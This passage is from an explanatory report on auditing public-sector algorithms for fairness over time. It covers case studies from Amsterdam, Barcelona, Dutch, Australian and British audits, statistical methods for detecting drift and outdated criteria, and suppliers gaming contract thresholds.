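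One possible reason is how past cases were selected. The base rates in the table appear to come from past investigations. If so, caseworkers' suspicions had proved right for 60% of non-Dutch people but only 47% of Dutch people, which fits the city's finding that caseworkers more often investigated Dutch nationals needlessly. The difference would then reflect how readily caseworkers suspected each group, rather than how often each group made errors. Researchers call the outcomes of such investigations selective labels, because an agency knows them only for the cases it chose to investigate. Reweighting balanced the groups within those cases, which did not guarantee balance among all applicants.

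Chance could also account for some of the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be 1.4 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With the same split but shares of 20% and 24.4%, the probability would be only about one in thirty. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely to find a large gap in at least one of them.

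Drift is possible too, since the pilot began more than a year after the last of the earlier applications. But the model also changed between the two trials, and so did the conditions under which staff judged flagged cases. Their decisions had no consequences in the first trial but affected real applicants in the pilot. The city has admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so reviewers may have applied it differently.

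The most likely explanation is that the correction fitted an unusual set of past cases and did not carry over to ordinary applicants, and that chance widened some of the gaps. The evidence for drift is weaker. None of this is certain, partly because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis for the journalists.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have at least halved the standard errors, but it would also have subjected thousands more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

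Stopping also had a downside, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, as saying that returning to the old process was also a decision. During the pilot the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If a system must be better than current practice to be accepted, that comparison needs to continue after launch.

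### Barcelona's shrinking gender gap

Barcelona's audit covers a longer period, from September 2017 to September 2022. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. An analyst there turns a vacancy into filters and search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* examines about 497,000 entries from those five years, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

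In those five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3. The agency had not retrained anything or made any documented attempt to close it. Over the same period, the shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. If half the candidates were women, and men were ahead in both years, the figures would be roughly these:

| | 2017 | 2022, if only the overall rate had halved | 2022 |
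|---|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 21.3% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Women shortlisted | 14.8% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Gap, in points | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

More than half of the fall in the gap would have happened even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, because shortlisting became rarer. If the agency had agreed to keep the gap below 5 points, it would have gone from breaching that limit to meeting it comfortably, even without treating women any better. A limit in percentage points becomes easier to meet whenever selection rates fall, so it can become outdated without any change to the system. The impact ratio does not have this weakness, and it improved here.

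*Applied and Filtered* suggests that applications grew faster than vacancies, which would lower everyone's chances. It cannot establish whether the remaining improvement came from fairer treatment or from a change in who reached the shortlisting stage.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. According to the audit, a check on overall selection rates, like those under New York City's hiring-tool law, would have ended with this result. The shortlisting figures are less reassuring when split by type of job.

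| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were at no disadvantage for the lowest-paid or part-time jobs, but the ratio was below 0.80 for mid-salary and full-time jobs. Within most sectors, the vacancies matched to women also had lower minimum salaries than those matched to men. An agency could therefore meet a four-fifths clause for all jobs combined while women were at a disadvantage for the jobs that pay enough to live on.

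People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contain practically none of them. They may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the dataset. An impact ratio cannot reveal their absence because it compares only people who are in the data.

The disparities could come from the mix of candidates, the platform or the analysts, and the audit does not attribute them to any one of these. The records contain no information about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of them don't state the candidate's gender. Nobody kept the analysts' search terms, and TalentClue did not disclose how its matching works.

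The ratios by type of job pool all five years, so the worst of them could come mostly from 2017 and 2018, when the overall gap was larger. The same person can also appear in many entries, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The reassuring figure for hiring depends on outcomes that the agency did not systematically collect from employers. Eticas, the company behind the study, sells audits, so it has an interest in recommending continuous monitoring. The change between 2017 and 2022 is still a good argument for monitoring, because an audit in either year would have given a misleading idea of the other.

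### Agencies that could not say whether their systems worked

Few public bodies have five years of figures, as Barcelona does. The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine systems against a list of basic requirements in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and only three met all of them. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that a supplier's algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The auditors recommended checking for bias regularly while systems are in use, as well as during design.

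The auditors had picked the nine partly because the risks were high, so the failure rate of two in three doesn't apply to Dutch government systems in general. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit ran a wider survey, asking 70 government organisations about their AI. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 141 had already ended. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations. If the systems counted as in use exclude the experiments, that is roughly 40 systems.

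Sometimes the organisation had never set a goal, and sometimes it had one but did not know whether the system was reaching it. A goal that nobody checks may have gone out of date, but the organisation could still find out by measuring. If there is no goal to go out of date, the organisation has to decide what the system is for before measuring can help.

The organisations reported the 2024 figures themselves, and the auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. About two-thirds of the systems mainly support internal work, such as turning speech into text, so not knowing how well they perform is often less serious than it would be for a system that screens benefit claims.

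In 2025, Australia's national audit office, ANAO, published an audit of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024. The auditors examined the 14 models deployed since July 2023 and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of them. The tax office had not monitored them for fairness either.

The tax office had no process for detecting drift and no defined measures that would lead it to retrain or retire a model. It also had not set technical performance criteria before deployment. A design document for one of the 14 models defined triggers for retraining, but nobody had approved it.

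The tax office had some excuse, since all 14 models were less than a year old. Ten were also designed to find patterns in data without known outcomes, and the office told the auditors that technical measures for such models are hard to develop. This is true of a true-positive rate, which depends on known outcomes, but the office could still have counted how many taxpayers each model flagged and recorded what staff found when they checked. The auditors saw no evidence that it had tracked the models' effect on its work.

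Older models that check claims for work-related expenses did have a reported measure, the strike rate, which is the share of completed reviews in which staff changed at least one claim. It was 97.86% for one model and 99.60% for another. The strike rate resembles precision and does not measure missed cases. If staff review 1,000 returns and adjust 980, the strike rate is 98% whether 2,000 other returns are wrong or 200,000. If taxpayers started making a new kind of mistake that the model couldn't recognise, it could miss every one of those returns without its strike rate falling.

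The tax office had recorded baselines before it introduced these models, but its regular reports did not compare results with those baselines, so readers could not tell whether the models had improved on the old way of choosing returns. The office also examined why men were overrepresented in these audits and concluded that men claim larger deductions. That may well be right, but it would explain only why the models pick more men. The office would also need to compare how often the models wrongly pick men and women.

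In May 2024, while the audit was under way, the tax office told staff to monitor performance regularly and review models every six months. It accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and set a deadline of December 2026 for monitoring its models across the organisation.

Staff in the city of Utrecht do not always follow the city's own rules on algorithms, according to *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025), Rekenkamer Utrecht's summary of its audit. It is therefore often unclear whether the city has done enough to reduce the risks.

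### Audits of police facial recognition

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, began publishing audits of police facial recognition in August 2025. The first covered the South Wales and Gwent forces, and ICO (2025) stressed that it was not approval for other forces. Later audits covered Essex Police and Leicestershire Police.

In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO calls on every police force to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the technology's design, its training data or the choice of people for a watchlist.

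The regulator reported on the whole series in August 2026. Winson writes in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the regulator found inconsistent compliance across five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The areas that needed improvement included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

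The number of recommendations is hard to interpret, because the 107 cover suggestions for good practice as well as breaches, and a thorough auditor will make more of them than a lenient one. The audits examined how forces govern their use of personal data, so they can show that a force does not test its system properly, but not how many people the system wrongly matches.

Regulators also depend on what agencies tell them. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complains that it learned only in late 2025 that the algorithm used to search the Police National Database was biased, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

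Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of a more recent inspection, which the police inspectorate reported on in November. The inspection covered retrospective searches, in which police compare a photograph from an investigation with stored images. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and that they need to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded blurred photographs or ones with several faces.

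These habits can change both how much harm errors cause and how often they occur. A force might accept one wrong match in a hundred searches because it expects an officer to check each match before approaching anyone. If officers skip the check, a wrong match can lead to an arrest, and the old limit no longer protects people as the force intended. Blurred photographs can also raise the error rate above the level found in tests with clear ones. The inspectorate's findings don't establish how common either problem is, but they show that auditors need to examine how staff use a system as well as its error rates.

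### Few audits measure the same thing twice

To prove directly that a criterion has gone out of date, an audit would have to measure both the system against the criterion and the harm the criterion was chosen to limit, at two different times and with the same methods. Annual reviews of the risk tool in US federal prisons come closer to this than most audits do.

Amsterdam measured false-positive shares repeatedly, but it changed the model between measurements. Barcelona has a consistent series of shortlisting rates, but no data on candidates' qualifications, so nobody can tell whether the agency passed over fewer suitable women in 2022 than in 2017. The Dutch, Australian and British audits mostly contain no error rates that a later auditor could compare with new ones.

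The lack of proof that old criteria have stopped working is therefore only weak evidence that they still work. An agency that measures nothing won't discover that its criterion is outdated, and the Australian and Dutch findings suggest that many agencies are in that position. Well-documented systems may also be unrepresentative, because careful agencies have less to fear from opening their records. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam, which tested for bias repeatedly, handed over its documents, code and data immediately.

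Rotterdam's audit office examined the city's use of algorithms again at the council's request, and its criticism was much milder than in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. That is encouraging about how the city manages its algorithms, but to find out whether fewer residents face needless investigations, someone would have to count those investigations in both periods.

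## How monitoring can show that a criterion is outdated

If Rotterdam counted needless investigations in two periods, it would learn whether the number had changed but not why. An office that suspects its criterion is outdated can check whether the system's inputs have changed, then whether its performance has changed, and then whether the criterion still tracks the harm that officials wanted to limit. Checking inputs is easy but reveals little about fairness, and only the last check, which compares the criterion with actual harm, can show that the criterion is outdated.

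### Have the inputs moved?

An input-drift detector compares the cases a system sees now with those from a reference period, such as the months before the acceptance test. It needs no outcomes, so an office can run it every day. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If *P* is the old distribution of an input, *Q* is the recent one and *M* is their average, the distance is

√[½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)]

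It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

In the warehouse example, one kind of claim went from 10% to 20% of the total, which gives a distance of 0.12. That exceeds the cut-off of 0.1 for significant drift that Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) used in *Is It Still Fair?*. They took this cut-off from a company that monitors drift, and they note that nobody has established a universal one. The result also depends on the choice of logarithm. With natural logarithms, the same change gives a distance of 0.0998, which is just below the cut-off.

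An alarm would show that the claims had changed, but not whether anyone was worse off. Precision can also fall without setting off an alarm. When the charity's checks prevented most of group B's errors, precision in that group fell from 47% to 19%. The system's inputs stayed the same, so the distance would have been zero. When group B's base rate fell to 4% because different people had moved in, precision fell to 25%. The distance would have been only about 0.10 even for an input that identified every error perfectly, and smaller for real inputs.

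Deho and colleagues tested whether drift predicts unfairness. They trained four ordinary types of model and 22 fairness-adjusted versions on older records, then evaluated them on later records using ten fairness measures. Their five datasets covered two courses at an Australian university, bank fraud, incomes and the COMPAS defendants. For each dataset, they calculated how much further the six most important inputs had drifted in one group than in the other.

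Neither the size nor the direction of that difference predicted the resulting unfairness. In one of the courses, the disadvantaged group's inputs drifted further than the other group's in both later periods, by 0.15 before the pandemic and by 0.20 in 2020. The researchers calculated that one model's gap in error rates went against the disadvantaged group by 6 points in the earlier period and favoured it by 7 points in 2020. On another fairness measure, the gap shrank from 7 points to 5 while the difference in drift grew.

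Deho and colleagues did find that unfairness was likely to be higher when important inputs drifted a lot and drifted much further for one group than for another. In the same course, one gap reached 28 points, whereas the bank data had little drift and little unfairness.

The study has only two later periods per dataset, and the researchers added artificial drift to the income and COMPAS data because those data had no dates. They also assumed that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stayed the same. That is doubtful for students in 2020, so a change in that relationship may have caused some of the unfairness that input drift failed to predict. The results still support treating a drift alarm as a reason to measure performance rather than as evidence about fairness.

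Accuracy can be just as hard to predict from the inputs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently harmed the network's performance, though they thought this change arguably looked the least harmful to a human.

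Another approach is to compare the groups' scores. *FairCanary*, a system by Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), ranks the scores within each group, divides them into equal-sized bins and compares the average scores of matching bins, such as the top tenth of each group. This can reveal a gap that doesn't show at the operating threshold. In their example, about 95% of both groups get a positive prediction at one threshold, but at a slightly different threshold, 60% of one group and 90% of the other do.

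The method requires data on each person's group but not on true outcomes. It treats diverging scores as a sign of unfairness, an assumption that fails when base rates diverge. If group B's errors became rarer and a retrained model correctly lowered that group's scores, the office would get an alarm even though the model had improved.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

The office can measure performance directly only after it learns which claims were wrong, and this takes time. Suppose investigators settle clear-cut errors in a month but need six months for disputed claims. If the office calculates precision from the cases closed so far, clear-cut errors will be overrepresented and precision will look too high. It should instead group flags by the month the system raised them and wait until investigators have closed nearly all of that month's cases. The figure will then be reliable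 but about six months old.

The office never learns some outcomes because it investigates only the claims that the system flags and pays the rest. It can calculate precision from those investigations, but not the true-positive rate, which also depends on the errors that the system missed. To estimate that rate despite these selective labels, the office can investigate a random sample of unflagged claims and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection.

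In the original example, the system leaves 8,300 claims unflagged, and 200 of them are wrong. If the office checks a random 5%, or 415 claims, it should find about 10 errors. Each claim had a 1-in-20 chance of selection, so each error found represents 20 missed errors, for an estimated total of 200. The system caught another 800 errors, so its estimated true-positive rate is 80%. The standard error is about 60 missed errors, so the true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 91%.

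The office can check some kinds of claims more often than others, as long as it adjusts the weights. Errors are probably more common among claims that score just below the threshold, so it might check more of those.

| Unflagged claims | Number | Share checked | Claims checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
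| All others | 7,300 | 5% | 365 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 8,300 | | 565 | 28 | | 200 |

Without the weights, the office would see that 5% of the checked claims were wrong and conclude that the system had missed about 411 errors, more than twice the true number.

This method works only if every unflagged claim has a known chance of selection above zero. If staff never check pensioners, weighting can't account for errors in their claims. The estimate will also be wrong if staff quietly replace people they can't reach.

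Random checks are a burden too, mostly on people who have done nothing wrong (about 405 of the 415 in the simple sample). The office could reduce the burden by checking documents without suspending payments, but a lighter check may miss errors that a full investigation would find. To see whether it does, the office could fully investigate a few of the sampled claims.

Missing group data can leave a fairness measure too uncertain to use, even when every outcome is known. Suppose the system flags 256 claims from group B, but 64 of them don't record the claimant's group. A quarter of the flags on the other 192 are correct. Even if the office knew that 64 of the unlabelled claims in its records belonged to group B, it wouldn't know which ones. Precision for the group could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 44%, and the office couldn't tell whether it met a 40% floor. The range would narrow if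 the unlabelled claims resembled the labelled ones, but people who decline to state their group may differ from those who state it.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the office wants to know whether precision in group B has fallen from its original 47%. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed, and it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If *p*₀ is the old precision and *p*₁ is the new one, the number of investigated flags it needs is approximately

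*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

About 37 flags are enough to detect a fall to 25%, but detecting a fall to 40% takes about 390. Group B had 256 flags a year after its base rate fell to 4%. At that rate, the office would collect 37 flags in less than two months and 390 in about 18 months.

So the office can detect a collapse in precision quickly but could miss a moderate decline for a long time. After six months, it would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, so a report of "no significant change" at that point would be weak evidence that precision had not fallen.

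The calculation also treats the original 47% as exact. If that figure came from a sample of similar size, the office would need about 770 flags from each period to detect a fall to 40%. A small office may have to pool its data with other offices or accept more false alarms. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together, though pooling helps only if the hospitals use the same model in similar ways.

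### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Few offices would wait 18 months before looking at the data. But if the office tests every month and acts on the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm is much higher than 5%, because each test could produce one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates this increase for medical trials in which researchers test all the data collected so far at regular intervals.

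| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited tests, a false alarm is certain. If the office instead tests each quarter's flags separately, the results are independent and a false alarm is likely to come sooner. After five years, or 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

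Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test from a betting game. Suppose a sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the system wrongly flags people in group B more often than people in group A. The office repeatedly draws one random claim from each group, using only claims that its checks have found to be in order. If the system flagged only the group B claim, the sceptic's money grows by 25%. If it flagged only the group A claim, the money shrinks by 25%. If it flagged both or neither, the money stays the same.

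If the two false-positive rates are equal, the sceptic can't expect to make money, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check the results after every pair and raise an alarm when the sceptic reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, the sceptic would typically reach $20 after about 175 pairs. The method by Chugg and colleagues does better than a fixed 25% bet by adjusting the size and direction of each bet based on earlier results.

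The contract allows a 5-point gap, so the office shouldn't raise an alarm over a smaller one. Chugg and colleagues handle this by subtracting the tolerance from the gap before calculating each payoff. They play one game for each direction and raise the target to $40 because there are two games. With a 5-point tolerance, detecting a 10-point gap takes roughly four times as many cases as with no tolerance.

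The test also works with non-random samples if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection, or can at least limit the error in estimating it. It assumes that the gap lasts once it opens, so it may miss one that soon closes.

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch sometimes raised false alarms more than half the time. Dividing the false-alarm allowance among the batches reduced false alarms but delayed detection. The betting test was usually faster at a given false-alarm rate.

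Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test for overall performance. It calculates an upper limit for the error rate in the original test data and a continually updated lower limit for the error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The method can use outcomes that arrive late and in batches, but it needs true outcomes and a measure of error with a maximum value. Its more general form allows the population to keep changing, as long as the cases are independent.

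That version tracks the average since launch, so years of good performance can hide a recent decline. Suppose a system misclassifies 11% of claims for three years and then 21%. If the tolerance is 5 points, the average would take three more years to reach the 16% limit, even with unlimited data. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and acting on the first alarm from any of them. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but if the office starts a test each month with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the first false alarm should take at least 20 months on average.

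*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the average error since launch has risen too far, and aims to raise correct alarms sooner.

### Monitors that run alongside the system

A runtime monitor is a program that reads each decision as the system makes it and updates an estimate of fairness. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) contrasts monitoring with changing a system's design, since a monitor works with the deployed system as it is. Monitoring therefore suits public bodies that can't inspect a supplier's model.

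Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built *FairMon*, which lets an office write a rule such as "warn if the false-positive rates differ by more than 5 points" in a single line and plots the result over time. They tested it on the COMPAS data, where checking the rule requires knowing each defendant's group and whether they reoffended within two years. A court using it on current defendants would have to wait two years for the reoffending data.

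Some rules can be checked using only data on the decisions. Baumeister and colleagues examined content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software handled more than 90% of the moderation decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but its share for German content often fell below 80% and approached 100% at weekends. This shows that the store treated languages differently, but it doesn't show which users got worse decisions.

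In the examples, a warning appears as soon as the estimated gap passes the limit. An optional setting steadies estimates from small samples, but it doesn't control the rate of false alarms. Chance alone could easily set off a warning in a group as small as group B.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a monitor that is probably right at any given moment from one that is probably right at every moment at once. An office that acts on the first warning needs the stronger guarantee, for the same reason that it needs a sequential test. They also show that no monitor can establish a system's long-run fairness without assumptions about how the system will change, since a coin that has landed tails a million times might land heads forever after.

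The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, by Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, comes closer to measuring harm. It tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores while a bank makes loans. The monitor must observe each applicant's score, group, loan decision and repayment, and it needs a rule for how each event changes the group's average. For example, if a repayment adds one point to a borrower's score in a group of *N* people, the average rises by 1/*N*.

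In one simulation, a lending policy designed to maximize reward became fairer in the long run than one that gave eligible people in both groups an equal chance of a loan. Loans that borrowers can't repay lower their credit scores, so a bank can meet a fairness criterion while the credit score gap it wants to reduce between the groups grows.

The bank can write down how a repayment changes a score, but a benefit office has no such rule for how an investigation changes someone's finances. Henzinger and colleagues also guarantee only that the estimate is probably right at any one moment, so an office that checks it constantly would get more false alarms.

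Cano and colleagues also describe enforcers, programs that override decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. An enforcer could stop a system from drifting away from a sound criterion, but if the criterion is outdated, the enforcer would change decisions about people to meet a target that no longer protects them.

### When treatment prevents the outcome

A successful intervention can make a correct prediction look wrong, as when someone predicted to miss a court hearing attends because the court phoned them. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) address this problem in hospitals by monitoring only patients who receive standard care. These patients tend to have lower predicted risks, so their overall results would be misleading. Feng and colleagues therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same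 predicted risk.

The method requires one of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without treatment. Under the second, clinicians may use unrecorded information to choose treatment, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain score would fall ill under standard care. Nurses notice signs that aren't in the records and give extra treatment to the patients most at risk, so only 15% of the remaining patients fall ill. If that figure later rises to 25%, the hospital can infer that the risk under standard care for everyone with that score has risen from 20% to 30%, but only if the nurses' choices still lower the figure by 5 points. The hospital can't assume this if the nurses have changed how they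 choose patients.

Feng and colleagues detect changes with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from the expected results until the total crosses a limit. They recalculate the limit over time to allow for changes in the patients and the model. They tested the chart on the records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. The total began to rise in May 2020 and crossed the limit late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and infections may have affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these possible causes was responsible.

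Too much trust in a model can delay an alarm. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, leaving few untreated patients in that range. The chart took much longer to detect an increase in the model's errors when the increase was mostly among high-risk patients, but trust made little difference when errors also grew among low-risk patients.

A court that phones every defendant above a certain score would have the same problem, because it would have no recent record of what such defendants do without a call. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding a model's recommendations where this is ethical, but a defendant who doesn't get a call may miss a hearing and go to jail. Random selection would be fairer when the court can't phone everyone anyway. If staff have time for 250 calls and the tool flags 300 people, a lottery could decide who gets one,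 and the court could learn from the other 50 how often such defendants miss hearings without a call.

In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng and colleagues (2023) simulate six monitoring procedures, which combine three criteria with two data sources, and conclude that some are better than others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, notes that causal monitoring depends on being able to identify the model's effect. It also describes a detector designed to distinguish changes caused by the model from other changes.

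### Does the criterion still track the harm?

All the methods above can show that performance has moved, but a criterion can be outdated even if performance hasn't. One way to see this is to write the total harm from false alarms as

harm = *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR × *h*

where *N* is the number of claims, *p* is the base rate and *h* is the average harm to someone whom the system wrongly flags. A limit on the false-positive rate controls only one of these factors. When the benefit office began suspending payments, *h* rose and everything else stayed the same.

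The office could measure *h* by following up with a random sample of people with sound claims, both flagged and unflagged. For example, it could ask them whether they missed a rent payment in the following two months.

| | When a flag meant a phone call | After payments were suspended |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 47% | 47% |
| Flagged people who missed rent | 2% | 15% |
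| Unflagged people who missed rent | 2% | 3% |

The office needs to compare flagged people with unflagged people because rents or wages may have changed too. The rate of missed payments rose by 13 percentage points among flagged people and 1 point among the others, so the suspensions probably account for about 12 points of the rise. With 900 needless flags a year, that is about 108 more people missing payments. The comparison assumes the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the suspensions, which the office could check against earlier years.

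Appeals and complaints are easier to count but harder to interpret, because they depend on who comes forward. Suppose the office wrongly suspends 100 people in each group, and 40 people in group A appeal but only 20 in group B. If every appeal succeeds, the office overturns twice as many decisions in group A, although it has harmed both groups equally. A more complicated appeal form could also halve the number of overturned decisions without preventing any mistakes. The office should therefore review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

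A harm measure also needs to be independent of the system. If investigators trust the flags, they may look harder for errors in flagged claims, which would raise measured precision. The office could ask a second investigator to judge a sample of claims without knowing which ones the system flagged.

Even a real change in outcomes can be ambiguous. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Davis and colleagues tracked the ratio of actual readmissions to the number a model predicted. The ratio showed no trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall. The hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model might have started to overstate the risk. If the hospital uses the model to judge its quality of care, a falling ratio could be good news. To find out which explanation is right, the hospital could check whether the ratio had also fallen at similar hospitals,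 since a local improvement in care would not explain a fall elsewhere.

Davis and colleagues add that clinicians may notice that a tool is no longer useful even when its measured performance has not declined. Staff reports are imprecise, but they can reveal a change that nobody thought to monitor. In the benefit office, the people who answer the phones would probably hear about missed rent before anyone saw it in a table.

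### A broken system or an outdated criterion

The office can check whether the software has changed by rerunning the saved cases from its acceptance test. If the results differ, the supplier has changed the system or someone has altered its settings. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) shows how an auditor can query a system on a fixed pool of cases, one at a time, and stop once there is enough evidence about whether it meets a fairness limit. Because the pool is fixed, this method can reveal a hidden update but not a change in the population. The office needs a random sample of recent cases to detect a population change.

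It can then compare the recent results with an independent measure of harm.

| Criterion, on recent cases | Independent measure of harm | Most likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Steady | Both are still sound | The harm is slow to appear, or nobody is measuring the right one |
| Missed | Rising | The system is failing a sound criterion | The criterion is outdated as well |
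| Met | Rising | The criterion is outdated | Something other than the system is causing the harm |
| Missed | Steady or falling | The criterion is outdated | The sample is too small to show the harm |

The court whose phone calls nearly halved missed hearings belongs in the last row, because the calls also pushed its measured precision below the floor. But an office should be slow to conclude that its own case belongs there, since harm is often harder to detect than a missed target. For example, detecting a rise in missed rent from 3% to 5% with the same power as before would take about 670 follow-ups.

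The office can use these checks to tell a supplier's update from a change of policy. After the update that raised most scores, the stored cases would produce far more false alarms than they did in the acceptance test, so the office would know that the system had changed. After the decision to suspend payments, the stored cases and the recent sample would both give the same error rates as before, but missed rent would rise sharply. The office would then have to reconsider the criterion or the suspensions.

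The fall in group B's base rate is harder to classify. The system would give the same results on the stored cases as before and would still meet the contract, but a much larger share of investigations in group B would be needless. The precision floor still serves its purpose if officials set it only to save investigators' time across the whole office, but it is outdated if they also meant it to protect each group from mostly fruitless investigations. Only a record of the office's reasons could show which they meant.

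## Gaming a threshold, and lobbying to change it

All these checks work best if the supplier and the office behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. But a supplier that will lose its contract if precision falls below 40% will look for the cheapest way to stay above that level, which may not help claimants. Improving a measured figure without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming. If gaming fails or costs too much, the people bound by a threshold can try to get it changed.

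### What a fixed number rewards

The benefit office's contract is easy to game because it sets a floor for precision and limits the gaps between groups, but has no minimum for the overall true-positive rate. Suppose the supplier raises the operating threshold until the system flags only the 500 most obvious cases, of which 400 are wrongly paid. Precision rises from 47% to 80%, and if the system treats both groups alike, the gaps stay at zero. But the system now misses 600 of the 1,000 wrongly paid claims instead of 200.

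A pass mark also affects where people put their effort. A supplier with several clients gains a lot from raising precision from 39% to 41% at one office, because that office then passes. It gains nothing from raising precision from 45% to 60% at an office that already passes, and little from raising it from 20% to 30% at one that would still fail. Results therefore tend to bunch just above the pass mark.

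Suppliers can also choose which results to report. Suppose a system really catches 80% of group A's errors and 72% of group B's, a gap of 8 points. In a test the size of one year's claims, the measured gap would fall within the permitted 5 points by chance about one time in five. A supplier that runs five such tests on separate samples has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one pass. It could then send the office an accurate report of one passing test and leave out the others.

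### Waiting times in English hospitals

The best-known evidence comes from health care. From 2001 to 2005 the British government published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital and ambulance trust in England, based largely on whether it met targets such as those for waiting times. The chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

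The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. However, when a regulator surveyed patients, 77% said they had spent less than four hours there, whereas hospitals had reported 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a 19-point gap is large.

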